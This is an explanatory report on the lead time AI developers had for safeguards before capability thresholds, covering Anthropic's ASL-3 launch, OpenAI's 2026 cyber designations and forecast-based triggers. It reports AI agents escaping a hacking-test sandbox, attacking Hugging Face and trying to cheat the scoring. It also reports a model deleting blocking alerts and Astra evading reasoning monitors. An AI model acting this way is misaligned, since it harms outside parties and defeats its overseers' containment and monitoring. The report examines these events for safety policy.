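After the February launch, Anthropic decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if tests had not shown that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted to be ready before the protections were required, and to start early because it expected to have to refine them in use.

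The public warning came in February, only about three months before Claude Opus 4 was released, so the filters could be ready in time only because work on them was already under way. If that work had started in February and taken the minimum of seven months, the filters would have been ready in late September, four months after the release.

### What Anthropic switched on in May

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The model did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tests for weapons work, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but it activated ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule that out, which was enough under its policy. It ruled out that the model had reached the next weapons threshold, which concerns help to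 state programmes.

*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (Perrigo) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, on the reasoning: "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out." Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, the same day under ASL-2 because its improvement was more modest. Some critics doubted that anyone could rule out that this model had reached the threshold too.

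The main safeguard against misuse was Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic designed them to stop a novice from getting the long series of answers needed for a weapons project, not to block every commonly available fact.

Anthropic expected people to look for jailbreaks, prompting methods that get around a model's safeguards. It was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any question in a subject. It offered rewards of up to $26,000 for reporting one and hired firms to watch forums and black markets for them. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), staff could often fix a weakness in one to ten days, but a fundamental flaw might take weeks or months.

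The best evidence that the filters worked came from an earlier version. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get past its filters on eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight, and those four needed about 50 hours on average. But the filters deployed in May were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so Anthropic warned that they might be easier to beat. Its staff and outside partners also tested near-final versions of the May filters and found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic said it had a remedy for each.

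Whether the filters were ready also depends on the standard. Anthropic's policy required them to be robust to persistent attempts at misuse, which the company interpreted as putting significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm. Anthropic acknowledged that others could reasonably read the policy more strictly, for example as covering unlikely routes too. Filters that met the company's interpretation could fail that stricter one. Perrigo notes that Anthropic judged its own compliance and would have faced no penalty for breaking the policy, except possibly damage to its reputation.

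### Which thieves the security measures covered

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect against theft. Access to the model weights now required a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and it expired automatically. Company computers blocked programs not on an approved list.

The least conventional control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Weights are large files, so a slow connection gives defenders time to notice a theft. For instance, copying a one-terabyte model at 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours. The limits were in force at launch, but Anthropic called them preliminary and expected to reach, "over time", a level where undetected theft would be very difficult.

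The ASL-3 standard covered criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, and state-backed hackers using broad methods not aimed at a particular company. It did not cover state programmes that target Anthropic, or the roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic argued that further testing should confirm that a model at this level would add little to what those attackers could already do. Perrigo reported that the company still considered itself vulnerable to attackers backed by nation states and aimed to be able to deter them by the time it needed ASL-4.

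### The change of 14 May

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch. It narrowed the group of Anthropic employees that the security standard had to protect against. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", defined as anyone who had continuing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. After the change, the standard covered only employees without such access.

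Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that the biological danger came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that too few employees could steal a model to significantly affect the risk. For its other threshold requiring ASL-3 security, on automated AI research, Anthropic said the main danger was an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, which does not depend on stolen weights.

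Critics objected that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered. If it applied to everyone who could work with the weights outside a locked-down interface, it might include a large share of the technical staff. Dean assumed that around 1,000 people at companies like Anthropic could work with the weights in December 2024, which would support that reading.

Critics also pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic still promised to stop criminals, but a company that isn't protected against an employee may not be protected against a criminal who has that employee's password. Requiring a second person to approve access helps, because one stolen account is no longer enough, though outsiders can't tell how consistently the rule applied.

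Anthropic's reasoning is plausible for biology, because a novice who wants help with a weapon would find it much easier to copy a published jailbreak than to obtain and run a stolen model. The critics' best reply was that someone might steal a model for commercial reasons and the copy might then spread to people with worse intentions. Their case was stronger for AI research, since a less careful rival could use a stolen model to speed up its own work.

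A good argument for a narrower standard doesn't explain why Anthropic adopted it just before the standard first applied. Critics suspected that Anthropic's security had fallen short of the old wording and that the company changed the wording to fit. They accepted that there were innocent possibilities, such as Anthropic having met the old standard with costly temporary measures it didn't want to keep. The policy let the company use interim measures to reduce the risk if ASL-3 safeguards were late.

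If Anthropic already met the old standard, it built ASL-3 security on time. If not, its work to protect against insiders was still unfinished seven months after it published its ASL-3 plans, and the true lead time is longer than the launch suggests.

### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI gave its first warning in February 2025, the same month as Anthropic. In its safety report on deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, it said its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. In April it added an automated monitor for dangerous biological and chemical requests to two new models, o3 and o4-mini.

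OpenAI repeated the warning more prominently on 18 June in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), which announced further safeguards and a biodefence summit in July. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* reports that OpenAI rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong safeguards should be. *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025) describes the difficulty that the same abilities make a model useful for both medical research and harm.

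On 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. Like Anthropic, OpenAI did this as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The model's safeguards at launch included training to refuse dangerous requests, constant monitoring of conversations by classifiers and reasoning models, and a process for acting against users who broke the rules.

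The June statement told governments and researchers what to expect, but it came only 29 days before the launch. That is too short to build any of these safeguards from nothing, so OpenAI must have been well into the work by then. The February warning came just under five months before the launch. OpenAI has not published a start date for its filters, so a comparison with Anthropic's seven months would be guesswork.

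Putting a monitor on o3 and o4-mini in April was useful because those models were below the High threshold, so OpenAI could learn from three months of real use before it had to depend on the system. Anthropic did something similar on a smaller scale when it invited testers to attack its new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before releasing Opus 4.

OpenAI and Anthropic described successful safeguards differently. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI executive said safeguards would need "near perfection", with staff quickly catching harmful uses that automated detection missed. Anthropic claimed only to have made misuse much harder. The executive was speaking in an interview, not setting a formal requirement, but a company held to that remark would need far more time for testing than one held to Anthropic's interpretation of its own standard.

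### Google's alerts

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety test results only later. The results showed that the model had set off the alert for cyberattacks. In response, Google planned to test its models' hacking ability more often and speed up work on safeguards. In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons longer before answering, set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

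The cyberattack alert therefore predated the one Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro in November. Google described the Gemini 2.5 result in a technical report in mid-June 2025, more than fifteen months before it could no longer rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching the critical level. That was enough time to build a filter and perhaps to harden security broadly.

An alert is a better warning than the statements by Anthropic and OpenAI because it has a defined meaning and comes before the threshold by design. But this design did not help people who used Gemini 2.5 Pro before the results were published. Google could also manage with a shorter warning on security than Anthropic, because its policy recommended only SL2 for a similar danger.

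### Did the warnings work, or did the releases wait?

The February results clearly led Anthropic to speed up work on its classifiers and commit its next top model to ASL-3 before testing could show a need. The company later reported in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it had been able to put ASL-3 in place alone and at reasonable cost.

Having safeguards ready at release is weak evidence that the company had enough notice, though, because the company chooses the release date. Anthropic argues that its policy pushes staff to finish safeguards in time, since late safeguards would stop it from selling a new model. Kaplan told Perrigo earlier in May, while Anthropic was still finalising the measures, that "we really don't want to impact customers". The safeguards and the model were finished in the same month. The safeguard teams may have met a fixed launch date, or Anthropic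 may have held the launch until they were done. Outsiders would need the original release schedule to know which happened.

Delaying a release also does not protect a model from theft. Opus 4 existed before 22 May, since outside testers had already used it. Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous, and some of its safeguards were still unfinished that month. If those included security controls and not just filters, the company was for a time storing the model under weaker protection than it thought necessary. Anthropic announced all the safeguards on one day and did not say when each began working.

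Other facts that would settle the question are also private. Anthropic has not published when it decided that it couldn't rule out that its model had reached the threshold. It withholds some test results and pass marks because they could help attackers, although it shares its full assessment with outside testers. Outside experts had audited the early design of its ASL-3 security and suggested improvements, but the standard required only a plan for auditing the finished controls.

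The largest unknown is when the danger began, if it began at all. In February 2026, nine months after the launch, Anthropic still described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

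Anthropic had its filters running early if Opus 4 was still below the threshold, but three months late if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already crossed it.

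## What happened when OpenAI's models reached its cyber thresholds in 2026?

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026 and first classified one as Critical on 1 September, just under seven months later. Both times, its filters against misuse by customers were running on release day, but its measures to contain models inside the company were not ready in time. In July, AI agents (models that work through tasks by themselves) escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI built much of the missing protection afterwards, while some of its training was stopped.

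### February: the first High model

In November 2025, OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of the High threshold but expected later models to cross it "in the near future". It then began to plan as though every new model could reach High, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*. GPT-5.3-Codex came out on 5 February 2026, so the public had two to three months' notice of a High model, about as much as Anthropic gave before Claude Opus 4.

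OpenAI had set pass marks on three hacking tests as early warnings. The tests covered professional hacking competitions, flaws in real web applications, and complete operations inside a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It completed 80 percent of the simulated-network scenarios, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex.

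Other evidence was weaker. The simulated networks lacked the defences of a well-protected target, and the model solved none of the multi-stage attack challenges set by Irregular, an outside security lab. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule that out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling the model the first that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

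At launch, OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests and was running automated checks on conversations. Staff could penalise accounts, and people who often used the riskier features had to verify their identity. OpenAI also sent some high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. OpenAI said the safeguards took a "months-long" effort, which is too vague to give a firm lead time. The safeguards were aimed at customers, because OpenAI's policy requires sufficient safeguards during development only for a Critical model.

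The February tests also gave an early sign of trouble inside the company. In two of the simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited a weakness in the test set-up instead of using the intended solution. In one case it removed the alerts that were blocking its progress, and it kept trying similar approaches after OpenAI fixed the weakness.

### July: a breakout during testing

To measure the most a model can do, OpenAI switches off the filters that customers face. It relied on sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) to contain the models during these tests. In the July test, ExploitGym, a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI let some agents reason about the unsolved tasks for far longer than its products allow.

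On 8 July, agents got past their isolation and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Most of this was the work of agents running on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their messages and written reasoning suggest that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat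 on it. Together, they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity in its own systems. It first connected the intrusion with its agents on 20 July and announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives three:

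- In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

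The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation in May and the decision on 20 July to stop the tests. This gap counts as a decision delay in the formula for the warning level, and better tests would not have shortened it.

### August: the pauses and the Critical designation

OpenAI imposed its first restrictions straight after the incident. It paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model behind most of the attack. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training of GPT-6 Astra.

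On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack, but on 19 July, agents running on another internal model from Astra's family had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems.

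On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause and a hold on the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after putting its new requirements in place.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI would not say that day when the general release would begin, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The general release began two days later, with advanced hacking help restricted to a small group of testers. Other users could get help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security.

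| Date | Safeguards in force | Missing or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Refusal training, conversation checks, account penalties and identity checks for customers | No requirement for sufficient safeguards during development at High |
| 8 July | Stronger customer filters, and sandboxes for internal tests | Customer filters and monitoring of agents' reasoning on the hacking tests |
| 7 August | Monitoring of all Astra work in which the model acts as an agent | Stricter isolation, tighter network access and stronger protection of weights, all under construction |
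| 18 August | Strictest controls required for all Astra and hacking-related work | Many projects paused until staff could move them to secure environments |
| 28 August | New requirements met for the largest training run | Some smaller experimental runs still on hold |
| 3 September | Stronger refusals, monitoring of customers' agents, and restricted access to advanced hacking help | Reasoning monitors that Astra can sometimes evade when instructed to |

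During the pauses, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research environments, closed routes to the internet, encrypted saved copies of Astra and greatly extended its monitoring. It already had tools that examined a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but before July it had used them mainly on internal coding agents and its leading training runs. Wider coverage takes substantial computing power, because the new system uses about 20 percent as much as the work it monitors.

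### How much notice there was

The High and Critical designations came 208 days apart. But OpenAI first suspected that Astra was Critical on 6 August, so the High designation came at most six months before a model that might already have been dangerous. If OpenAI had started building a new filter on 5 February and taken seven months, Anthropic's minimum, it would have finished on 5 September, two days after the release. Instead, it improved its existing filters with each launch, which is faster.

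Six months was too short for slower work such as security hardening, which Anthropic has scheduled to take 14 to 16 months. To finish a 14-month programme by 7 August 2026, OpenAI would have had to start in June 2025, eight months before its first High model.

OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion, moving from "cannot rule out" to the Critical designation. Those days gave it no advance notice, because Astra already existed. Containment and weight protection for Astra were due by 7 August at the latest, and OpenAI was still installing stronger weight protection that day.

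The dates are also a rare measure of how fast a company can improve containment in an emergency. OpenAI restarted its largest training run 39 days after it linked its agents to the attack. That is much shorter than most of the recorded lead times, but OpenAI had stopped a lot of research and moved staff onto the work, and it already had many of the tools. The 39 days also cover only the controls OpenAI considered sufficient for that run. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again in late September, which casts doubt on whether those controls were enough.

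### The case that the trigger worked

On 7 August, without waiting for proof that Astra was Critical, OpenAI paused work that fell short of the new requirements and added monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The model stayed under stricter controls for the 25 days it took to settle the question. This is how a precautionary trigger should work, and OpenAI gave up research time to follow it.

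Some evidence also suggests that the safeguards improved. OpenAI built simulated tests, modelled on the July incident, in which an agent could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. In a separate set of attempts to get around the models' restrictions on hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent.

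However, much of the slowdown began before the trigger fired. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company tightened its training and testing controls after the Hugging Face incident, and "soon after" determined that Astra might be Critical and tightened them further. OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the incident. The threshold accounts for the extra restrictions on Astra from 7 August, but nobody outside the company can tell how strict they would have been without the incident. Before July, OpenAI believed it had tested and validated its sandbox, so it might have judged its existing containment sufficient for a Critical model.

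Nobody independent has confirmed that the new controls work, either. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Their remit covered the agents' behaviour up to 13 July but not OpenAI's planned fixes, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. The report is strong evidence of what the agents did, but it can't show whether OpenAI was ready to restart training on 28 August.

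OpenAI's own results are also a reason for caution. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. It also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. One of the main safeguards that OpenAI extended in August was therefore already less effective on Astra, the model that had made the safeguard urgent.

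### The case that containment came too late

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI had not designated Critical, so a developer could have followed the policy exactly and still had the July incident. OpenAI's rule on safeguards during development therefore took effect after the harm it was meant to prevent.

One response is that the threshold was in the right place but OpenAI's tests missed the crossing. The Critical level covers models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the incident showed agents working together could "successfully attack hardened production environments". That is close to the definition of Critical, and the incident happened nearly four weeks before OpenAI said it could not rule out that level for Astra.

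The comparison is inexact because the agents pooled the computing power of hundreds of separate runs and used credentials that others had exposed online, whereas OpenAI's definition concerns a single model. But an attacker could also run hundreds of agents. If models are much more dangerous in groups, a trigger based on testing them one at a time will fire late, even if each test is accurate.

Containment must also be ready earlier than customer filters, because a developer needs it before testing a powerful model's hacking ability with the filters off. The result of that test comes too late to trigger containment, because the model could already have escaped during the test. The trigger has to be something the developer knew beforehand, such as an earlier model's results.

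GPT-5.3-Codex produced such a result in February, when it passed all three early-warning tests and exploited weaknesses in the test set-up. If the High threshold had required monitoring of internal tests as well as filters for customers, OpenAI would have had five months to extend its monitors before the July breakout. That would probably have been long enough, since the work later took 39 days.

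It is less certain that the monitors would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But that monitoring is newer than what OpenAI had in July, and OpenAI improved it during the investigation, when it knew what kind of behaviour to look for. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

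An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Responders confirmed the 27 June alert, and under this rule they would have stopped the test two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. Unlike the new sandboxes and monitors, the rule took no time to build.

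## How would a trigger based on forecasts work?

Under a forecast-based trigger, a developer starts building a safeguard once it estimates more than a set chance, such as 20 percent, that its models will cross a capability threshold before the safeguard could be ready. The developer doesn't have to wait for a test result, which matters for safeguards that must work before the test, such as the containment OpenAI lacked in July 2026. No major developer is known to follow a rule like this with published numbers, but the EU's code of practice already calls for companies to provide many of the inputs such a rule would need.

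Setting a warning level also requires a forecast, because the developer has to predict how fast capability will grow. A forecast-based trigger can also use other evidence, such as plans for a much larger training run, and can give earlier notice than a test score. In the 32-hour example, no warning level gave enough notice for a chip feature that takes three years, but a developer can still use a forecast to decide whether to order the feature this year or next.

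### The probability rule

Let T be the number of months until a developer's models cross the threshold, L the lead time of the safeguard, and p the highest chance of being late that the developer will accept. The developer starts building when

P(T ≤ L) > p

Suppose forecasters estimate a median of 12 months until models cross the threshold, with a 10 percent chance that they cross it within 5 months. A lognormal distribution suits this kind of forecast because it rules out negative times and treats errors as multiples, so models are as likely to cross in less than half the median time as in more than twice the median time.

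The two figures determine the whole curve. Its spread is ln(12/5) ÷ 1.28, or about 0.68, because the 10th percentile of a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations below the middle. The chance of a crossing within t months is Φ(ln(t/12) ÷ 0.68), where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point.

For a filter that takes 6 months to build, the chance that models cross the threshold before it is ready is about 16 percent. For a security programme that takes 18 months, the chance is about 72 percent. If p is 20 percent, the developer would start the security programme at once but could wait to start the filter.

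Work on the filter can't wait long, though. If a month passes without a crossing and the forecasters learn nothing else, the chance of a crossing in the next 6 months rises to 21 percent, and the work must start. A developer that updates its forecast only every three months should use the chance of a crossing within 9 months, because the filter would take that long to be ready if work began after the next update. That chance is 34 percent, so work on the filter would have to start immediately too. Any delay in approving the work lengthens this period in the same way.

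A less certain forecast usually makes the trigger for a fast safeguard fire earlier. If the median stays at 12 months but the 10th percentile moves from 5 months to 3, the chance of a crossing within 6 months rises from 16 to 26 percent. So a developer can't justify waiting by saying that nobody knows when the capability will arrive.

The 72 percent figure also means the security programme will probably be late even if work starts today. With p at 20 percent and the same spread, the developer should have started when the median was still 32 months away. The table gives the median forecast at which work has to begin for other lead times and values of p.

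| Lead time | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 months | 14 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| 18 months | 55 months | 43 months | 32 months | 18 months |
| 36 months | 111 months | 86 months | 64 months | 36 months |

A developer that waits until the median forecast equals the lead time (the last column) will be late half the time. To limit the chance of being late to 20 percent, it should order a three-year chip feature when the median is still more than five years away. Forecasts of distant dates tend to be less certain than forecasts of near ones, which would make the figures in the first three columns even larger.

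### How to choose p

Starting work on safeguards now is worthwhile if the chance of a crossing, multiplied by the loss from being late, exceeds the extra burden of starting now. The right value of p is therefore the break-even point, which is the extra burden divided by the loss.

Suppose starting work on a filter today costs $4 million more than waiting, because staff will have to redo some of the work for a later model. Being late would delay a release and lose the company $20 million. Then p is 20 percent. If starting to protect model weights today costs an extra $300 million, and a theft that the protection would have stopped costs $6 billion, p is 5 percent.

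Only the extra cost counts, since the developer must eventually pay for the safeguard anyway if the capability arrives. For an expensive safeguard built in stages, as in the 18-month example, this means a low p for design and a higher p for construction.

A developer bears most of the cost of starting safeguards early, while most of the harm from a stolen model or a biological attack would fall on people outside the company. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore set p too high, so there is a case for a regulator to set p, or at least to see how the company chose it.

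### Forecasts in the EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that deals with forecasts.

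Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, define risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do. Measure 1.1 calls for each signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It must also describe, in broad terms, the safeguards that each tier will require.

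A signatory that complies has thus written down the forecast and the safeguard. To apply the probability rule, it would also need the lead time and p, which the code does not require.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the measure into a form for companies to fill in. The company gives the probability that it will exceed its current highest tier within a stated number of months, along with the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, its reasons and its assumptions. The form's stated purpose is to have safeguards ready in time, but it has no space for how long they take to prepare. The draft also requires a company to reach SL3 before it develops a model that reaches the example tier for cyberattacks. To be sure of meeting that condition, the company must predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

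Measure 4.2 of the code requires a signatory to act if the risks from a model are unacceptable, or if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that they soon will be. Before it goes on developing, selling or using the model, the signatory must take measures to make or keep the risks acceptable, such as restricting the release or adding safeguards.

Samwald and colleagues do not say how likely an outcome must be to count as "reasonably foreseeable", or how near it must be to count as "soon". In the example above, a company could argue that a crossing with a 16 percent chance of happening within 6 months isn't reasonably foreseeable, and that one with a 72 percent chance of happening within 18 months isn't soon. A signatory could remove the ambiguity by reading "soon" as "within the lead time" and "reasonably foreseeable" as "having a probability above p". Measure 4.2 would then work as a forecast-based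 trigger.

The duty is stricter than the probability rule because it determines whether the company may proceed, not just when it must start building safeguards. That gives the company a reason to avoid calling a risk foreseeable. A rule that only required it to start building would be easier to apply honestly.

The code's other provisions cover only the near future. At least once a year, signatories review their frameworks and consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months. In the report on each model, they describe their plans for developing it further over the next six months, and which new safeguards they plan. A 12-month view is long enough for a misuse filter but too short for Anthropic's hardening programme, let alone SL5. The estimates under Measure 1.1 have no such limit, so a signatory could forecast a crossing in 30 months and still pass its annual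 review without starting work.

Signatories must also include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for weak tests, safeguards that fail and improvements in the model after testing, but it doesn't have to allow for the time it takes to build a safeguard. Google DeepMind's buffer doesn't allow for that time either.

### Pooled forecasts

The code lets signatories use forecasts and surveys that they produce with other companies. The Signatory Taskforce, in which the companies meet the European Commission's AI Office, discussed forecasting at its third meeting, in March 2026. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the taskforce considered how to estimate when AI systems might reach higher levels of capability. One idea was to combine the companies' estimates into an industry-wide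 view.

No decision on pooled forecasts is public. The taskforce met again on 17 July, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes discussions of other topics, including when a company may cite a competitor's unsafe model as a reason to proceed with its own. The AI Office published its own report on 3 August, and Digital Magazin's account of it, *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, doesn't mention pooled forecasts either. At the July meeting, the AI Office did explain how companies can study the way people use a released model. This could help forecasters, because the code asks signatories to make their best efforts to collect such information for their timeline estimates.

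No signatory appears to have published an estimate in the form that Measure 1.1 describes. Under the code, signatories give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it, but they don't have to publish the estimates. The nearest public equivalents are Anthropic's statement about early 2027 and OpenAI's goal for March 2028, both on automated research. Neither gives a probability, and OpenAI's is a goal rather than a forecast.

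Pooling forecasts across companies would average out some individual errors and make it harder for one company to choose a convenient date. But the trigger concerns a particular company's models, and an industry average is misleading for the company in the lead. If the leader's own median is 12 months and the pooled median is 20, with the same spread, using the pooled forecast lowers the estimated chance of a crossing within 6 months from 16 percent to 4 percent. The company most likely to need a filter soon could then use that lower estimate to justify not building one. A leader would have to use the pooled forecast only as a check on its own.

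### Anthropic's "observe or expect" threshold

When Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in October 2024, it wrote that "quantitative predictions may become necessary" in the future. Its current policy contains no probabilities, but one capability threshold, for AI that automates research, includes an expectation.

Models can reach this threshold in two ways. They could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate. It must also be plausible that automated research explains much of the increase and will lead to further acceleration.

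The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. Doubling this rate means making two years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, from a threefold increase in computation and a threefold improvement in methods, it would have to grow about 81-fold in one year to double the rate.

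The word "expect" allows Anthropic to treat the threshold as met before the acceleration appears in its measurements. This helps because measuring a yearly rate takes months, and by then the faster progress has already used up part of the notice. But Anthropic does not say how confident it must be or how far ahead it may look. One manager could take "expect" to mean more likely than not within a year, and another nearly certain within a month.

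A company that expects the doubling has already reached the capability threshold, not an earlier warning level. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry have security roughly equal to SL4. The time between expecting the doubling and its happening could be much shorter than the time needed to build SL4. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and call for lighter versions of the same safeguards.

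Even the definition has been hard to write. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if progress were constant or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic wanted to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and it admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize", partly because nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without AI tools.

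If the pace of progress doubled, every other trigger would also give less notice. For example, if capability has been doubling every four months and starts to double every two, a warning level that gave ten months' notice would give five. A developer that expects to meet this threshold should recalculate the start date for every safeguard it hasn't finished.

### Flood forecasts and the Red Cross

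The Red Cross already releases money based on forecasts, under a scheme called forecast-based financing. Aid agencies traditionally raise most of their money after a disaster, so they can do little in the days between a flood forecast and the flood. Under the scheme, staff and donors agree in advance which forecast will release the money and what staff will spend it on. When a forecast reaches the agreed level, the money goes out without further approval. In November 2015, for instance, the Uganda Red Cross acted on a flood forecast by handing out supplies such as water purification tablets.

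Flood forecasters run their model dozens of times with slightly different starting conditions and use the share of runs that produce a flood as its probability. The Red Cross then decides how often it is willing to act in vain. If it accepts doing so up to half the time, it can act on any forecast of at least 50 percent, provided the forecasts are accurate. The acceptable rate depends on the action. Purification tablets are cheap and keep for a long time, so staff can hand them out at a fairly low probability. Moving a village is costly and disruptive, and people who have moved for nothing may not move again.

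An AI developer could use the same kind of advance agreement. If its board approved the budget and the work beforehand, to start when the forecast probability reached a stated level, the decision delay would fall almost to zero.

The Red Cross can check its flood forecasts against years of river records, but AI developers have very few past threshold crossings to check theirs against. A developer also saves a lot of money on safeguards by predicting that a crossing is far off, while the weather services that produce flood forecasts gain nothing by predicting a dry week.

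### Gaming, auditing and needless cost

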